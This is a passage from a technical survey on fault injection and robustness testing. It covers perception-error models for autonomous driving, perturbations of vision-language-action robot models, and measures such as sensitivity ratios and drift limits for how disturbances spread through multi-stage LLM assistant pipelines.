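Neither PSNR nor LPIPS, two measures of how much an image has changed, predicts how badly a detector will do. The mildest fog does more damage than the strongest compression when measured by PSNR, but less when measured by LPIPS. Elastic distortion, which warps the image, is milder at level 3 than at level 2. It also moves the objects without moving the boxes that mark their correct positions, so part of the measured loss in detection accuracy is a scoring error.

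Cars often also carry a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses a suite of 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also applies snow, fog and motion blur to both sensors at once, since bad weather affects both. Corrupting only one sensor at a time would overstate how much the other one helps.

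### Altering the detector's output

A corrupted image tests the detector and the planner together. Testers change the detector's object list to see how the planner alone handles a particular error. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes missed objects, false objects, wrong classes and wrong measurements, such as a shifted box or a wrong distance. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds late detections, positions that drift steadily, and blind regions where everything disappears.

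Adding noise to an object's distance can also distort the planner's estimate of its speed. Suppose testers add a random error of about 0.5 metres to the distance, independently in each frame, and the frames are 0.1 seconds apart. If the planner calculates speed from two successive distances, the speed will typically be wrong by √2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or about 7 metres per second, so a parked car would seem to move back and forth. An error that stays the same from frame to frame would leave the speed correct and test only how the planner handles wrong distances.

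A detector's confidence scores can also be miscalibrated, meaning, for example, that the share of objects scored 0.9 that are real is above or below 90%. To imitate an overconfident detector, testers can convert each score p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), square the odds and convert the result back to a score. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.99, and a score of 0.3 becomes 0.16. Planners often receive only objects that score above a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, the planner no longer receives the object that originally scored 0.3. Average precision, the standard accuracy measure for detectors, would stay the same even though the planner lost objects, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which squaring the odds doesn't change.

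### Noise in hidden features

Some components pass on embeddings or other hidden features, which are numbers a network computes on the way to its final output. Unlike an error of 2 metres, an error of 0.02 in a hidden feature has no meaning by itself. If an engineer multiplies all the features by 10 and divides the next layer's weights on them by 10, the system behaves exactly as before, but noise of 0.02 in the features has a tenth of its former effect.

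Noise also grows with the number of features, since independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of d features has a length of about σ√d. With 1,000 features and σ = 0.02, the length is about 0.63, which is large if the feature vector itself has length 1.

As with query vectors, testers can choose the size of the noise by measuring how far the features move under a familiar change to the image, such as light blur. The noise would still have an unrealistic direction, because it changes each feature separately while real blur changes many together. Testers can imitate blur more closely by recording the differences between the features of clean and blurred images and adding those differences to the features of other images.

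### Why persistent errors do more harm

Testers often draw a detector's errors from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, independently in each frame. Real detectors do worse at long range and in bad light, and an object they miss in one frame is often still missing in the next. A perception error model reproduces such patterns. Piazzoni and colleagues write the planner's response as

R = DP(W + E)

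where W is the true list of objects, E is the error that the sensors and detector introduce, and DP is the planner's driving policy. In a simulator, W is known exactly, so the model can add E directly and nobody has to generate artificial camera images.

To build a model of a detector's errors from data, testers run the detector on recorded drives with known objects and measure when it fails. *CoPEM* (2022) gives each zone around the car its own chance of detecting an object and its own distribution of measurement errors. In *EMPERROR* (2024), Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a detector's errors, and the resulting noise raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85%. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) notes that engineers can also base these models on their knowledge of the task. Piazzoni and colleagues wrote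 their models by hand, so their results show which error patterns matter to a planner but not how often real detectors produce them.

They modelled missed objects with a two-state Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. If a detected object has a chance a of disappearing in the next frame, and a missing one has a chance b of returning, then

share of frames missed = a ÷ (a + b)

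average gap = 1 ÷ b frames

Testers can therefore make the gaps longer without changing the total number of misses.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, which remembers objects between frames, drops the vehicle after 9 missed detections in a row, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. Suppose two detectors each miss the vehicle in 20% of 200 frames. The first misses at random (a = 0.2, b = 0.8), while the second tends to miss in consecutive frames (a = 0.025, b = 0.1).

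| | Scattered misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Frames missed, on average | 40 | 40 |
| Separate gaps, on average | 32 | 4 |
| Average length of a gap | 1.25 frames | 10 frames |
| Chance that a gap reaches 14 frames | 0.2¹³, about 1 in a billion | 0.9¹³, about 25% |

Both detectors find the vehicle equally often, but only the second is likely to cause a crash.

Piazzoni and colleagues found the same effect when they ran the driving software Apollo in a simulator, at least 30 times per experiment. When the car followed another vehicle to a red light, detecting that vehicle in more frames reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections mattered far more. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), gaps of more than 0.4 seconds were enough to delay emergency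 braking on highways, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object.

Adding Gaussian noise to a pedestrian's position made little difference to safety in Apollo, even when the noise's standard deviation reached 12% of the distance. In one scenario, where the pedestrian was standing in the road, the car failed even with perfect perception, so that scenario can't show much about the effect of noise.

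Scattered errors can still be dangerous. In another scenario, the software detected a pedestrian crossing the road in every frame but sometimes failed to recognize them as the same person from one frame to the next. As the chance of this error approached 50%, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, didn't predict that they would cross the vehicle's path, and failed to brake. This error matters more for a crossing pedestrian, who is a danger only because of where they are heading, than for another vehicle straight ahead, which is in the way whatever its speed.

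False objects also do more harm when they last. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) describes one that stayed ahead of a car for 19 seconds. No single frame required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², which is mild, but the required braking added up to a 7.2 m/s loss of speed. This is an estimate calculated from the car's motion, without running a planner. By the paper's thresholds, 65% to 93% of detection errors were not critical, so testers who alter objects at random will spend most of their runs on non-critical errors.

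### Equal detection accuracy, unequal driving

In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Hoang and Ho (2026) tested how changes in detection affect a simple braking controller. They penalized each decision for braking too little, braking unnecessarily or changing the command. In two tests, they replaced a detector with another that found nearly the same share of real objects (less than 1 percentage point apart). Among the frames where the swap changed the penalty, the penalty rose in 52.4% in one test and 45.5% in the other. One swap lowered the total penalty by 4.9%, and the other raised it by 9.3%.

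Better detection helped overall. Three clear upgrades lowered the total penalty by 31% to 37%, although each still worsened about two in five of the decisions it affected. In one frame, running a detector at higher resolution revealed a bus it had missed before. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software misjudged its position from the single camera image, so the controller braked hard. This error had not shown up at the lower resolution because the detector missed the bus.

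The effect also depends on the planner. In 79 frames, changing the resolution affected both the braking controller and a second planner, and in 40 of those frames it helped one and harmed the other. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore advises comparing planner-based scores only when they come from the same planner.

These results cover single decisions. When Hoang and Ho let a simulated car continue for 8 seconds, 70 of the changes affected its safety, but only 57% of those affected it in the same direction as in the single-decision result. The 95% interval was 40% to 73%, so they couldn't tell whether a better single decision leads to safer driving.

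*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that standard accuracy scores correlated strongly with simulated driving results across the detectors it tested, which is a reason to keep using them. They correlated more strongly with the overall driving score than a score based on a planner's behaviour did, which had a correlation of 0.78. The study used only one planner. Its findings are compatible with Hoang and Ho's if large differences in detection accuracy usually affect driving results while small ones don't. A company choosing between two detectors of nearly equal accuracy should therefore run both with its own planner.

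It should also run that planner with the true objects. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), one planner succeeded in 89.7% of driving events with perfect object lists and another in 56.8%. A better detector can do little to prevent failures that occur even with perfect lists.

### Robots that turn images and words into movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", and outputs a robot's movements. Most of these models also receive the robot's joint positions (proprioception). *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 40 simulated tasks with 22 perturbations at three severities. Each model made 200 clean runs and 13,200 perturbed ones. The table gives average retention by where the noise entered.

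| Where the noise enters | Kinds | Examples | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body sensing | 3 | Wrong or missing joint positions | 54.0% |
| Vision | 10 | Blur, blocked view, moved camera | 55.4% |
| Language | 4 | Typos, vague or distracting instructions | 56.4% |
| Action | 3 | Delayed or lost commands | 60.8% |
| Environment | 2 | Extra objects, changed weight or friction | 73.8% |

Overall retention ranged from 50.2% to 64.6% across models, but under motion blur it ranged from 2.3% to 68.6%. UniVLA had the lowest retention under blur. It succeeded in 79% of clean runs but in only about 11 of its 600 runs with blur. It kept around 60% of its clean success under random image noise, so a tester who used only random noise to represent bad images would have missed the failure under blur. Similarly, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its clean success when given distracting instructions,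 but about 65% with the other three language perturbations.

Testing three levels of blur exposed different weaknesses. As the blur increased, the retention of the model π0.5 fell from 67.0% to 35.6% and then 0.5%. TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three levels, so it lost about a third of its successes under the mildest blur and no more under stronger blur. This pattern is odd enough to be worth checking with a version of the perturbation that leaves the images unchanged.

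Delayed commands did more harm than lost ones for every model, with an average retention of 47.7% against 70.2%. But the two tests aren't equally severe, because a delay of one to five steps affects every command, while the other test drops only 5% to 20% of them. For body sensing, the software replaces some readings with the previous ones at the mildest level and with zeros at higher levels, so the kind of error changes along with the severity. The overall score counts each of the 22 perturbations equally, so vision makes up almost half of it.

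### Estimating how errors pass from one component to the next

Comparing success rates doesn't reveal how long the effect of an error lasts. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, estimate this from the times at which errors occur. For a component that receives data from one upstream component, their formula for the error rate at time t is

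λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tⱼ))

Here λ₀ is the rate at which the component makes errors of its own, and the sum runs over the times tⱼ of all earlier upstream errors. Each upstream error immediately raises the rate by α, and the increase then fades at a speed set by β. If there are several upstream components, each adds a sum with its own α and β.

Suppose a component that works out where objects are (a localiser) makes 0.1 errors per second by itself. An error by the object detector immediately raises that rate by α = 0.4, to 0.5 errors per second. The increase then decays at a rate of β = 2 per second, so half of it is gone after ln 2 ÷ β, or 0.35 seconds. Each detector error causes α ÷ β = 0.2 extra localiser errors on average, so five detector errors lead to about one more localiser error.

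The error log doesn't record which localisation errors came from upstream, so the method estimates the probability that each one arose in the localiser itself. This probability is λ₀ ÷ λ(t), which is 20% right after the detector error in the example. The method uses these probabilities to improve its estimates of λ₀, α and β, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats until the estimates settle. Comparing every error with all earlier ones takes too long for large logs, so Pan and colleagues split the log into short periods and look for connections only within each period. If the periods are too short, the method misses real connections and underestimates α.

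They tested the formula on a simulated car by injecting errors into two detectors, one for camera images and one for lidar, and recording errors in the localiser. The error rates imitated snow, rain and fog. For fog, each detector had a 60% chance of an injected error. They fitted the formula to the first 180 seconds of each run and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. Its predictions were more accurate than those of three models that ignore upstream errors. The difference was small when they injected errors throughout the run and large when they injected them in bursts. This is to be expected, since a steady stream of upstream errors raises the downstream rate by a steady amount, which a model can fit without data on the upstream errors.

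Pan and colleagues don't report the fitted α and β for the simulated car, so the experiment supports the formula's predictions more than any particular estimate of how strongly errors spread. The formula also assumes a constant λ₀. On a real road, fog could directly disturb both the detector and the localiser at once, and the formula would attribute some of the localiser's own errors to the detector. Testers can reduce this risk by injecting detector errors at random times in otherwise steady conditions.

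## Measuring how a disturbance spreads through the system

The error-rate formula for the simulated car treats each output as either right or wrong, but most of the voice assistant's outputs can also change by degrees. A rewritten query, for example, can lose one word or turn into a different question. Testers therefore measure the distance between each component's output in a noisy run and its output in the clean run. They can then see where the disturbance grew and where it faded.

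### A distance for each type of output

It would be simpler to treat every output as text and use one text distance throughout, but this can hide the change that matters most. Suppose the company adds a router that decides where the assistant should look for an answer, and noise in a recording changes the router's output like this:

| Field | Clean run | Noisy run | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look | help pages | order database | 1 |
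| Product | heater | heater | 0 |
| Days since delivery | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Summary | asks about returning an opened heater | asks about the return of an opened heater | 0.02 |

As two pieces of text, these records might be only 0.03 apart, because nearly all their words are the same. But the assistant will now search the order database, which contains no return policy. A comparison field by field makes the flipped category obvious. This is why Nilayam and Nayak used different distances for categories, documents and text when they measured noise floors. The table adds their distances for lists and numbers:

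| Output | Distance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category or yes/no value | 1 if it changed, otherwise 0 | "help pages" and "order database": 1 |
| Set of documents | 1 − (shared documents ÷ different documents in the two sets together) | two sets of ten that share six: 1 − 6/14 = 0.571 |
| Ordered list | items to insert, delete or replace ÷ length of the longer list | A B C D E and B A C D E: 2/5 = 0.4 |
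| Number | difference ÷ larger number | 15 and 50: 35/50 = 0.7 |
| Text | 1 − cosine similarity of the embeddings | the two summaries above: 0.02 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The right distance measure also depends on what the next component does with the output. If the answer writer reads every passage, it may be enough to compare the sets of passages and ignore their order, but if a length limit cuts off the last ones, order matters too. A change from 29 to 31 days is a distance of only 0.06, but it puts the customer past the 30-day limit.

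Testers average the distances between corresponding fields to get one distance for a whole record. With equal weights, the router's two outputs are 0.255 apart. Nilayam and Nayak suggest giving double weight to fields that control what runs next and no weight to fields that no later component reads, although they used equal weights in their experiments. Doubling the weight of "where to look" raises the distance to 0.404.

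Text distance is the least reliable of the five measures. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a software check designed to raise an alarm when the cosine similarity between an instruction and its rewritten version fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm for 56 changes that broke the meaning. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", which left the similarity at 0.96, a distance of 0.04. The harmless change often produces the larger distance, because a faithful paraphrase can replace almost every word while a reversal may change only one. In Frias's tests, the best embedding models could usually distinguish reversals from paraphrases when both kept equally many of the original words. He tested only ten pairs per condition and audited only one system in use.

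Other examples also show that text similarity can stay high when a negation reverses the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) adds "very well" to a long sentence about funding, which lowers the similarity to 0.96, while negating the sentence lowers it only to 0.98. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" have a similarity of 0.80 to 0.96 across three embedding models, one of which Nilayam and Nayak use. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that such similarity mainly reflects the topic and leaves out negation. As with transcripts, testers should compare numbers, product names and negations separately, and use the text distance only for the rest.

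### Checking a distance against known damage

Testers can check a distance or score before relying on it by making changes of known size and seeing whether it reflects them. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) did this with 4,973 workflows, which are lists of steps with rules about their order. It used language models to remove, merge or reword 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps, then compared the 44,757 altered versions with the originals using seven common scores. The table shows average results for five of these scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

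| Change | Score | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps removed | Matching steps and links (Graph F1) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Steps removed | Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Steps removed | Language model as judge | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Steps merged | Order of steps (Kendall's τ) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Steps reworded | Matching steps and links | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
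| Steps reworded | Shared words (BLEU) | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Steps reworded | Language model as judge | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Graph F1 fell steadily as more steps were deleted. The judge detected missing steps but barely distinguished 30% deletion from 50%. Embedding similarity rose between those two levels because the software compared steps in order from the top and stopped when the shorter workflow ended. With half the steps deleted, it compared an average of three early steps, which the deletions had displaced least.

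A score that works on average can still fail on individual cases. Kanda and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when Graph F1 drops below 0.75. This alarm missed 41.6% of the workflows that had lost 30% of their steps, and it went off for 21.5% of the workflows in which half the steps had been reworded without changing their meaning. Graph F1 matches steps by their embeddings, so it can count a heavily reworded step as missing.

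The percentages measure how much of each workflow the researchers changed, not how much harm the changes did. Nobody ran the workflows, and losing a trivial step counted as much as losing an essential one. The median workflow had only six steps, and the researchers rounded up, so "10%" often meant one step in six. For the voice assistant, testers could remove one, two and then three facts from a reply, and reword another copy without changing any facts. A useful distance measure would give a larger value with each missing fact and a small one for the rewording.

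### Sensitivity ratios

Once each output has a distance, testers can compare the change that enters a component with the change that leaves it. The idea is older than language models. Hiller, Jhumka and Suri (2001), in *An approach for analysing the propagation of data errors in software*, introduced a measure called error permeability to find the software modules most exposed to spreading errors. Nilayam and Nayak define the sensitivity ratio of the link from component i to component j as

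σᵢⱼ = average of dⱼ ÷ dᵢ

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the distances between the two components' outputs in a pair of runs. They leave out pairs in which dᵢ is 0.01 or less, because dividing by almost nothing gives meaningless ratios. A link with a ratio above 1 is an amplifier, and one with a ratio below 1 is an absorber.

Suppose noise changes the assistant's rewritten query by 0.20. The retriever's new list of ten documents shares six with the old one, a distance of 0.571, and the answer changes by 0.12. The ratios are

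query to documents: 0.571 ÷ 0.20 = 2.86

documents to answer: 0.12 ÷ 0.571 = 0.21

The retriever amplified the disturbance, and the answer writer absorbed most of it. But the answer writer also receives the query directly, so some of the changes counted in the ratio of 0.21 may have come from the query rather than the documents. To separate the two effects, testers can alter only the retriever's copy of the query.

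The two ratios also mix different units. The smallest possible change to a set of ten documents is one replacement, a distance of 0.18. If a query changes by 0.05 and one document changes as a result, the ratio is 3.6. The choice of weights also affects the ratio. If the router's input had changed by 0.30, the output distance of 0.255 would give a ratio of 0.85 and make the link an absorber, while the distance of 0.404 would give a ratio of 1.35 and make it an amplifier, even though the router is the same in both cases. Comparing the same link before and after a change to the system is therefore safer than ranking different links by their ratios.

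An average ratio can also hide a threshold. Suppose testers measure ten pairs of runs and get a ratio of 0.3 in eight of them and 4.0 in the other two. The mean is 1.04, which suggests that disturbances pass through almost unchanged, but none of the ten did. The median of 0.3 describes the typical pair but misses the two large jumps. This can happen when most new wordings bring up the same pages and a few bring up entirely different ones, so testers should look at all the ratios before summarising them.

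Nilayam and Nayak found this pattern in a commercial conversational system they call System P. A query rewriter, a message classifier and a check for sufficient context all take the user's message as input. A search stage then gathers documents, a planner decides what to do next, up to five times, and a reply writer composes the answer. The researchers ran 500 messages three times each at temperature zero and calculated the ratios from the differences between runs, without injecting any noise.

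| Link | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter to search | 1.128 | 0.650 | 0.994 |
| Rewriter to planner | 0.297 | 0.141 | 0.27 |
| Classifier to planner | 0.857 | 0.327 | 0.041 |
| Search to planner | 0.295 | 0.230 | 0.27 |
| Search to reply writer | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.04 |
| Planner to reply writer | 1.069 | 0.537 | 0.14 |

Both links with a mean ratio above 1 had a median well below it. On these links, 52% to 65% of the pairs had a ratio below 1, and 12% to 23% had a ratio above 1.5. The largest ratio was about 7.

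The last column measures how much more often the downstream output changes when the upstream one does:

λᵢⱼ = P(dⱼ > 0 | dᵢ > 0) − P(dⱼ > 0 | dᵢ = 0)

In the invented clean rerun of the voice assistant, the passages changed for 24 of the 40 questions with a new query and for none of the other 360, so the lift is 24/40 − 0 = 0.6. In System P, the search results almost always changed when the query did and almost never otherwise. The link from the classifier to the planner has a high ratio but hardly any lift, because the planner's output changed about as often when the classifier's stayed the same. That ratio is poor evidence that changes in the classifier's output caused the changes in the planner's.

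### What can inflate a ratio

The same problem affects the question-answering system whose noise floors Nilayam and Nayak measured, which searches twice before it answers. Its second query changed by 0.28 on average even when the first stayed the same. From their figures, it changed by about 0.32 when the first query changed too, so most of that movement would probably have happened anyway. The link between the two queries has a ratio of 3.23, which looks like strong amplification, but the ratio is large because that movement was divided by small changes in the first query. Testers should always report how much the downstream output varies when the upstream output is identical.

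The other commercial system, System Q, has even higher ratios. A fast and a slow language model read each message in parallel, and the system then either replies quickly or runs a search, a reranker and a reply writer. The link from the fast model to the reranker has a ratio of 9.0, but dividing the reranker's noise floor (0.538) by the fast model's (0.180) gives only about 3. The 9.0 is probably higher because it is an average of ratios, which a few tiny denominators can dominate. For example, a downstream change of 0.5 after an upstream change of 0.02 gives a ratio of 25.

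The 24,693 pairs in System Q also carry less information than their number suggests. They come from 1,497 runs of 209 different messages, and some messages occurred far more often than others. A message that occurs 100 times contributes 4,950 pairs, while one that occurs three times contributes three, so averages over all pairs mainly describe the most common messages.

The measurements were still useful. The reranker had by far the highest noise floor in System Q, but its link to the reply writer had a ratio of only 0.34, so most of its variation never reached the reply. The team found that removing the reranker improved replies and made them vary less, although Nilayam and Nayak give no figures for this. The ratios alone could not have justified the removal, since a good reranker should also react strongly to a new query. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) gives a similar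 warning about the layers inside a language model. The layers that typos disturbed most were not the ones where restoring the undisturbed values helped most.

Estimates from logs can also confuse cause and coincidence. By definition, the sensitivity ratio covers pairs in which only one upstream output differs. In System P, however, an ambiguous message can unsettle the rewriter and the classifier in the same run, and the planner's reaction to one then counts towards the ratio of the other. Nilayam and Nayak propose to separate the influences with a regression,

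dⱼ = Σ αᵢ dᵢ + Σ γᵢₖ dᵢ dₖ + unexplained change

where αᵢ is the effect of upstream component i with the others held constant, and γᵢₖ is the extra effect when i and k change together. This works only if the logs record every shared cause. *Inference of Component Effect on System Performance* (2026) describes the problem as a causal graph in which other components influence both the component under study and the performance of the system. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) estimates how often an error at one stage accompanies an error at the next, and concedes that this can't distinguish transmission from coincidence. Injection largely avoids the problem, because the tester changes one output and leaves the others alone.

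### Following a disturbance along a path

To estimate how a disturbance travels through several components, Nilayam and Nayak multiply the ratios along the path. In the heater example, 2.86 × 0.21 = 0.60, which is the total change in the answer divided by the change in the query (0.12 ÷ 0.20). For a single pair of runs this always works, because the distance in the middle cancels out. For averages it may not:

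average of products = product of averages + covariance

The ratio between query and documents is 0.3 in the eight ordinary pairs and 4.0 in the two with large jumps. The ratio between documents and answer might be 0.1 in those eight pairs and 0.9 in the other two, perhaps because the searches in those two found a different return policy. The averages would then be 1.04 and 0.26, and their product is 0.27, but the average of the ten actual products is 0.74. Multiplying the averages would hide most of the effect, because the largest changes in the documents also had the largest proportional effect on the answer.

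In System P, the products came close to direct measurements. From the classifier to the reply, the product was 0.916 and the measured ratio 0.879. From the rewriter to the reply, they were 0.356 and 0.366. Nilayam and Nayak conclude that interactions are negligible in this system, but two comparisons are thin evidence, and a disturbance in the rewriter can reach the reply in three ways:

| Path from the rewriter to the reply | Product |
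|---|---|
| Through search | 0.353 |
| Through the planner | 0.317 |
| Through search, then the planner | 0.356 |

The published figure is the largest of the three. Adding the effects of the paths gives about 1.03, almost three times the measured ratio, possibly because the ratios overlap. For example, the ratio from the rewriter to the planner probably includes changes that went through search. The fit is worse for the question-answering system, where multiplying the ratios for the four successive links in the chain gives 0.33, but the measured ratio from the first query to the answer is 1.19. Random variation in the later components may explain part of the difference.

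Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, add up the contributions of all paths instead. They describe each change with four numbers between 0 and 1, for factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the sources and irrelevance. For every agent they fit two matrices. A converts changes in the messages an agent receives into a change in its input, and M converts the change in its input into a change in its output. If W holds the combined effect M × A for every link between agents, the predicted changes in all outputs are

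(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) M b

where b is the change that the injected error makes directly in the agents' inputs, I is the identity matrix, and L is the number of links in the longest path. Each power Wᵏ covers the paths with k links. Fitting the two matrices separately keeps an agent's own reaction apart from whatever its messages brought in, which reduces the overlap between paths.

They tested this with three Qwen models and six ways of connecting agents. The method predicted well which conditions would let errors spread most, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression directly from the injected change to the final output. It was hardly better at predicting the size of the changes, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression, on scales from 0 to 1. The language model that scored the changes also saw a description of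 the injected error, which may have influenced its scores even though it was told not to use the description as evidence. For now, such predictions are more useful for deciding where to test first than for replacing an end-to-end test.

Yu and colleagues also checked how many measurements it takes to estimate a ratio. With 100 measurements, the spread of the estimated average was 19% to 24% of the spread with five. The usual square-root rule predicts 22%, so 100 is not a special threshold, and halving the uncertainty from there would take about 400 measurements.

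A cruder measure is the number of later stages that an error corrupts. *OrchestraBench* (2026) injected one error at the first stage of chains with three to seven stages, built with Claude models. Averaged over four kinds of error, the number of corrupted stages rose by about 0.9 for each added stage, so these errors usually persisted through the chain. Tool errors, however, corrupted no later stages, because the agent redid the calculation itself.

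### When a disturbance changes the path

A disturbance can also change which components run. Nilayam and Nayak compare two runs in three respects: how often each component ran, which decisions the system made about what to do next, and what the outputs contained. If component i ran cᵢ times in one run and cᵢ′ times in the other, the difference in calls is

D = Σ |cᵢ − cᵢ′|

They also record whether the two runs used different sets of components. For the injected runs in the table, they replaced the rewriter's prompt in System P with other versions.

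| Difference between two runs | System P, clean | System P, new rewriter prompt | System Q, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different decisions | 12.9% | 37.5% | 25.1% |
| Different number of calls | 3.3% | 9.5% | 23.7% |
| Different set of components | 16.2% | 46.9% | 20.6% |

The question-answering system always runs the same five steps, and none of its 1,500 pairs showed any of these differences. In System P, the share of runs with different decisions roughly tripled, which Nilayam and Nayak attribute to the new prompts. But the clean figure covers all 500 messages, while they injected changes into only 115, chosen because the system was already close to deciding differently on them. Those 115 would probably have varied more in clean reruns too, so the prompts' effect may be smaller than the increase implies.

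The same rate of path changes can have different causes. The table gives the share of pairs with different decisions for four injected changes in System P.

| Injected change | Different decisions | How the change spread |
|---|---|---|
| New rewriter prompt | 37.5% | New query, different documents, then a flipped category in the planner's output |
| Different message type from the classifier | 36.5% | Planner's output changed by about 0.27 and the reply by 0.53 |
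| Classifier certain that a web search is needed | 75.9% | An extra web search ran |
| Context check says that nothing is missing | 63.4% | The system skipped its document search |

The new prompts and the different message type changed decisions almost equally often, so a tester who looked only at that rate might apply the same repair to both. The obvious place to start for the new prompts is the search, where small changes in wording brought in different documents, while for the message type it is the planner's reliance on a single label. After a new rewriter prompt, the planner's output typically moved by only about 0.01 even though a category had flipped, so a tester who watched the overall distance would have seen almost no change.

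Nilayam and Nayak also look for the smallest disturbance that changes the path:

βᵢ = smallest dᵢ at which the system decides differently

The estimated minimum for the rewriter in System P is about 0.25. The true value could be lower, because the new prompts mostly changed the query by 0.70 to 0.75 and few changes were below 0.4. Collecting more runs may lower the estimate but cannot raise it. For the planner, the estimate from clean runs was 0.102, but with new rewriter prompts the path changed when the planner's output had moved by about a tenth of that. Neither figure is a safe margin. A more informative report would give how often the path changes at each size of disturbance, for example in 3% of runs when the query moves by less than 0.2 and in 40% when it moves further.

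### Changes that do no harm

A run that takes a different path may still reach the right result. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) found a detour or a loop in 51.2% of 1,294 successful runs by agents that operate software through its screens. Other detours make the run fail. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes two runs of the same task that began identically. One finished in six steps, while the other switched to a different tool at step 6, made 32 more calls off the usual route, and never wrote the required file.

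A large distance between two answers doesn't always mean an error either. To the heater question, the assistant might answer "Yes, until day 30, less a 10% fee" in the clean run and "You have 15 more days, but we'll keep a tenth of the price" under noise. The wording differs a lot, but both answers are correct. If the clean answer was wrong, a large change may even correct it. The ratios and path changes in Nilayam and Nayak's main experiments measure only how much two runs differ. Testers therefore also need to judge whether each answer is correct, and should look first at large changes that turned a right answer into a wrong one.

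### Drift limits

The same measurements can help a company decide what to retest after it changes a component. The cautious policy is to retest everything. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of important tests after any change to the model version, prompts or ranking method, and after major updates to the documents. *CASPER* (2026) also calls for retesting after changes to model settings, ordinary code and external tools, and notes that teams that update their systems continuously need to keep the cost down.

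Nilayam and Nayak propose a limit for each link instead. It is the upstream change beyond which the downstream component is likely to vary more than it does in clean reruns:

τᵢⱼ = smallest t for which P(dⱼ > noise floor of j | dᵢ > t) ≥ α

The company chooses the probability α. To estimate the limit, testers take pairs of logged runs and raise t step by step until the probability reaches α. After a change to component i, they run a set of test questions through the old and new versions, measure dᵢ, and retest component j only if dᵢ exceeds the limit. In Nilayam and Nayak's experiments, some links had a limit of zero, so any upstream change required a retest, while for others the probability never reached α.

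Suppose the appliance company changes the query rewriter's prompt, which moves the queries by 0.12 on average. If the limit on query movement is 0.08 for the retriever and 0.20 for the answer writer, the company retests the retriever. It can't skip the answer writer yet, because the new queries may also change the retrieved passages. If the passages move beyond the answer writer's limit for passages, the company retests the answer writer too.

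α must be chosen carefully because the noise floor is an average, so many clean reruns exceed it. If a third of them do, setting α at 0.3 would probably put the limit at zero even for a link that carries no disturbance. The average upstream change can also look small even when a few changes are serious. If the new prompt drops the word "not" from 5 queries in 100, the average distance will barely change. The company should therefore check flipped categories, numbers and negations one by one, and retest any component that a change of path could activate.

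The limits also depend on the version of the system that produced the logs. Nilayam and Nayak advise re-estimating the ratios after a large change to a prompt, model or index, and the limits need to be re-estimated then too. Ordinary logs may not contain a disturbance as large as the one a new model introduces, so the company should still run a small end-to-end test even when a change stays within every limit.

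## Finding which component is responsible

A sensitivity ratio shows where a disturbance grows, but a large change may do no harm, so the ratio alone can't identify the component to repair. Testers can look for that component in four ways. The table assumes they have already run the 400 questions once without noise and once with it.

| Procedure | What it can establish | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
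| Find the first component whose output deviates | Where the checks first detected a change | None, if the testers saved every output |
| Count each component's deviations over many cases | Which components deviate most often | None, unless there are too few cases |
| Replace one output with its clean version and rerun | How many answers the replacement rescues | Up to 400 partial runs per output |
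| Inject noise at two points, singly and together | Whether the two disturbances do more harm together than separately | 400 runs per combination |

Unlike finding and counting deviations, replacing an output or injecting noise can distinguish cause from coincidence, at least for the questions and noise tested.

### The first deviation

Testers can suspect the component whose output changes first, but which component that is depends on the checks. If the check on the transcript accepts "50" in place of "15", the first violation appears in the query, and the testers blame the rewriter for correctly copying a wrong number. With a stricter check, the recogniser is flagged first in nearly every case, including those where the answer is right, because street noise changes some word in most transcripts.

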